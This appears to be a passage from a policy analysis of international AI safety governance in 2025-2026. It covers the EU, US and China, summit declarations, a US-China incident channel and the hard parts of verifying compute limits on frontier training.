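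The American and Chinese positions reversed at the Paris summit of February 2025. China, the EU and dozens of other countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. The statement dealt mostly with access, work and the environment, and hardly at all with catastrophic risk. China and the EU could both sign it partly because it required little of its signatories.

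The United Nations offers a forum that includes every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to publish an annual summary of research on AI's risks and benefits, but it may not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. Its reports could give the EU and China an agreed set of facts to start from.

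### Competing initiatives in 2026

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 12 members in Asia, 10 in Africa and six others: Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Serbia and Russia. These total 28. If China is the 29th, no EU member signed.

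The organisation's members are to promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), a Chinese government announcement. It mentions no tests, limits or inspections. The next day, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. So far, the organisation's appeal seems to lie more in help with using AI than in rules for controlling it.

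Finland and Norway led a different initiative, published on 21 September, two days before a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Reports disagree about who signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eight are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. France and Britain were not on the list, which remained open to new signatories. Kazakhstan had also joined the Chinese organisation, so governments do not have to choose between the two.

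The signatories want developers to let independent experts test models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross certain levels of capability. The signatories did not commit to creating it.

President Trump rejected global regulation of AI and dismissed talk of existential risk as a hoax. On 29 September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the EU would keep pressing for an international safety agreement anyway, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. She also called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies.

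France tried to involve the United States through the G7, which France chaired in 2026. At ministerial meetings in September and October, its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). A White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. France could publish only a summary in its own name and planned to try again in December.

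On 9 November President Macron gathered about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video, and launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Nine companies appear on both lists, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Japanese developer Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list.

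The texts differ by one significant word, verification. The Dutch version and the host's own, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian version does not. None of the versions explains how verification would work.

The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They acknowledged that users might strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, but didn't promise a remedy. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability when harm crosses borders.

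The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, since the signatories set no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists no EU institution among the participants, although the Commission's AI Office can already demand much of what the companies promised.

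### The American and Chinese channel

While France was seeking American support, Washington was negotiating with Beijing. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but they are the part of American AI policy that China most wants to change.

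Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Infocom pointed out that the White House had not specified when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

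The main result in Shenzhen on 19 November was an understanding about weapons. Describing it on television the next day, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is much narrower and could allow a drone to pick its own target, as a Russian one apparently did in Zaporizhzhia in July, if the strike was not considered major.

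Neither government has explained how Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House included it in its published account.

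Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the missing definitions matter because the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Unless governments specify which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends, so that a person is "involved" without exercising any judgement.

Trump told a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. Three days before Shenzhen, his administration had tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to American chips. The two countries have agreed to talk about accidents while competing as hard as before, which may be all that either wants.

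No European took part in the talks. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at Bruegel, called Europe "non-existent" as a partner in dialogue on AI, according to The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table*. Russia was closer to the discussion, since Trump and Xi met jointly with Putin after their own meeting. If American and Chinese officials decide between themselves what counts as an incident, they may leave out cases that matter to Europeans, such as an AI agent that damages a German company but threatens neither American nor Chinese security. Europe could still benefit if the channel prevented a crisis, and the talks do it no political harm.

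### Slowing down while staying ahead

Some American developers want more than a hotline. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

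In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading American developers. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. He has long supported chip controls to keep democracies ahead of China, and those controls make it easier for American developers to slow down without falling behind.

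Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, or 210 days. By a rough calculation, a little over two waits of 90 days, or three and a half of 60 days, would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept up their speed and American ones made no other progress during each wait. In practice the lead would last longer, because American companies could improve other things while they waited, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. But Washington could slow down alone for only a few generations of models before it had to give up its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

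China has shown no interest in slowing down. The Business Times reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls to do so as "fear-mongering". Beijing has an obvious reason to be suspicious, since China would stay in second place if both countries slowed down while the United States was ahead and still withholding chips. But Xi also talks about keeping AI under human control, so Beijing may object less to discussing the danger than to letting American companies set the timetable.

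The White House does not want a slowdown either. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. European governments that favour a slower pace therefore have more support in some American laboratories than in either capital.

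### What the EU and China discuss

The EU's main new channel with Beijing is about trade. On 29 June 2026 Maroš Šefčovič and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, opened the Trade and Investment Consultations in Brussels. They set up groups on the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. They also agreed to exchange trade data and explain their licensing policies, according to *EU, China launch trade talks to ease tensions* (Bicer, 2026).

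At their second meeting, in Beijing on 8 and 9 October, China said it would keep using a fast-track procedure for rare-earth exports to the EU. In return, the EU promised to work with its members on priority licences for dual-use sales to China. The two sides also agreed to give advance warning of some export restrictions, but accounts differ on which ones. The Brussels Times (2026) describes warnings about the listing of "entities" (companies and organisations), while Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* describes notice before "items" (goods) are added to a control list.

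If European carmakers had known in advance about the rare-earth licences of April 2025, they could have stocked up on magnets. But a Chinese trading company that learned the EU was about to list it could rush out its last deliveries to Russia or move the business to a new company. The EU would therefore be wiser to give notice about goods than about companies, though giving notice about some goods would also harm its interests. Chinese chipmakers, for example, have stocked up on DUV machines before each round of controls.

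None of the working groups deals with AI safety. After the October meeting, a Chinese commerce ministry official named AI, new energy and the digital economy as promising areas for cooperation, according to Global Times' *China, EU demonstrate willingness and wisdom to resolve trade differences through dialogue*. This grouping suggests that the official was presenting AI as a commercial opportunity.

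EU commissioners also discussed AI with Chinese officials at a High-Level Digital Dialogue in September 2023, but the meeting covered many other topics, such as data and product safety. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI governance in 2024. The round table in Hangzhou brought together advisory bodies with no power to commit anyone. In July 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *The Mission of China to the EU Holds the Third Event* (2026), China's mission in Brussels held a lecture on AI for more than 150 people, including EU officials. These contacts could help officials get to know each other, but none gives a European official a Chinese counterpart to call about an AI accident.

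The trade consultations offer an early chance to raise AI safety, because ministers will speak by video in January 2027 and meet again in March. Adding it to their agenda would be quick, but might tempt one side to trade safety for market access. A separate technical channel would avoid that, and would need experts from the Commission's AI Office instead of trade negotiators.

### What a verifiable agreement would need

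A promise to be careful is impossible to check, so an agreement between rivals would have to limit something that outsiders can measure. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used in training, which the AI Act and China's draft export list already use for their thresholds.

Suppose countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 calculations without outside tests. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. With *N* such chips, the time needed to reach the limit is

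*time* = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × *N*)

which is about 29 days for 100,000 chips and 290 days for 10,000. The larger cluster would draw some 70 megawatts for its chips alone, so satellites and electricity records could reveal it, but it could break the limit between two quarterly inspections. The smaller one would need only about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would therefore need frequent checks of large sites, and a register of chips to find small ones.

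They would also have to see what the chips were doing without learning trade or military secrets. The hardware could record how much work it does and which other chips it communicates with, but not the data itself. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the records. No two rival governments have yet tried such a system on AI chips. A developer could also split a training run across several sites, or improve a finished model with further training that resembles normal use. As methods improve, developers need less computation to produce the same abilities, so negotiators would have to keep revising the limit.

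Which countries gave up most would depend on the limit chosen. No Chinese model had reached 10^26 calculations by late October, so that limit would initially restrict only developers in other countries, mainly American ones. A lower limit would also affect China, but it would cover many more models and require many more inspectors. Any deal would also need an agreed response to violations that could take effect before the violator gained an advantage.

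The EU could contribute more to such a system than its few frontier models suggest. ASML has records of the lithography machines it has sold and serviced, which could help inspectors estimate how many chips a country can make. But ASML's customers would object to sharing those records, which would also leave out other suppliers' machines. The EU could also draw on the AI Office's power to test foreign models offered in the EU, and on the work of the Commission's research centre with Chinese models. Unlike China, the EU belongs to the international network of public AI testing bodies that the Paris Call's signatories want to strengthen.

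The AI Office may be short of staff, has no authority over military AI, and cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen on its own. Member states would have to supply the intelligence needed to find hidden sites. The EU could not replace the United States or China in an agreement on frontier training, but it could test parts of such an agreement first.

An international incident form would be an easy first step. Developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Officials could use that requirement as the basis for a short form that records the time of the incident, the model involved, the systems affected and whether the model was still running. China could use it without joining the Paris Call, and so could the United States, which rejected France's group partly because it feared bureaucracy.
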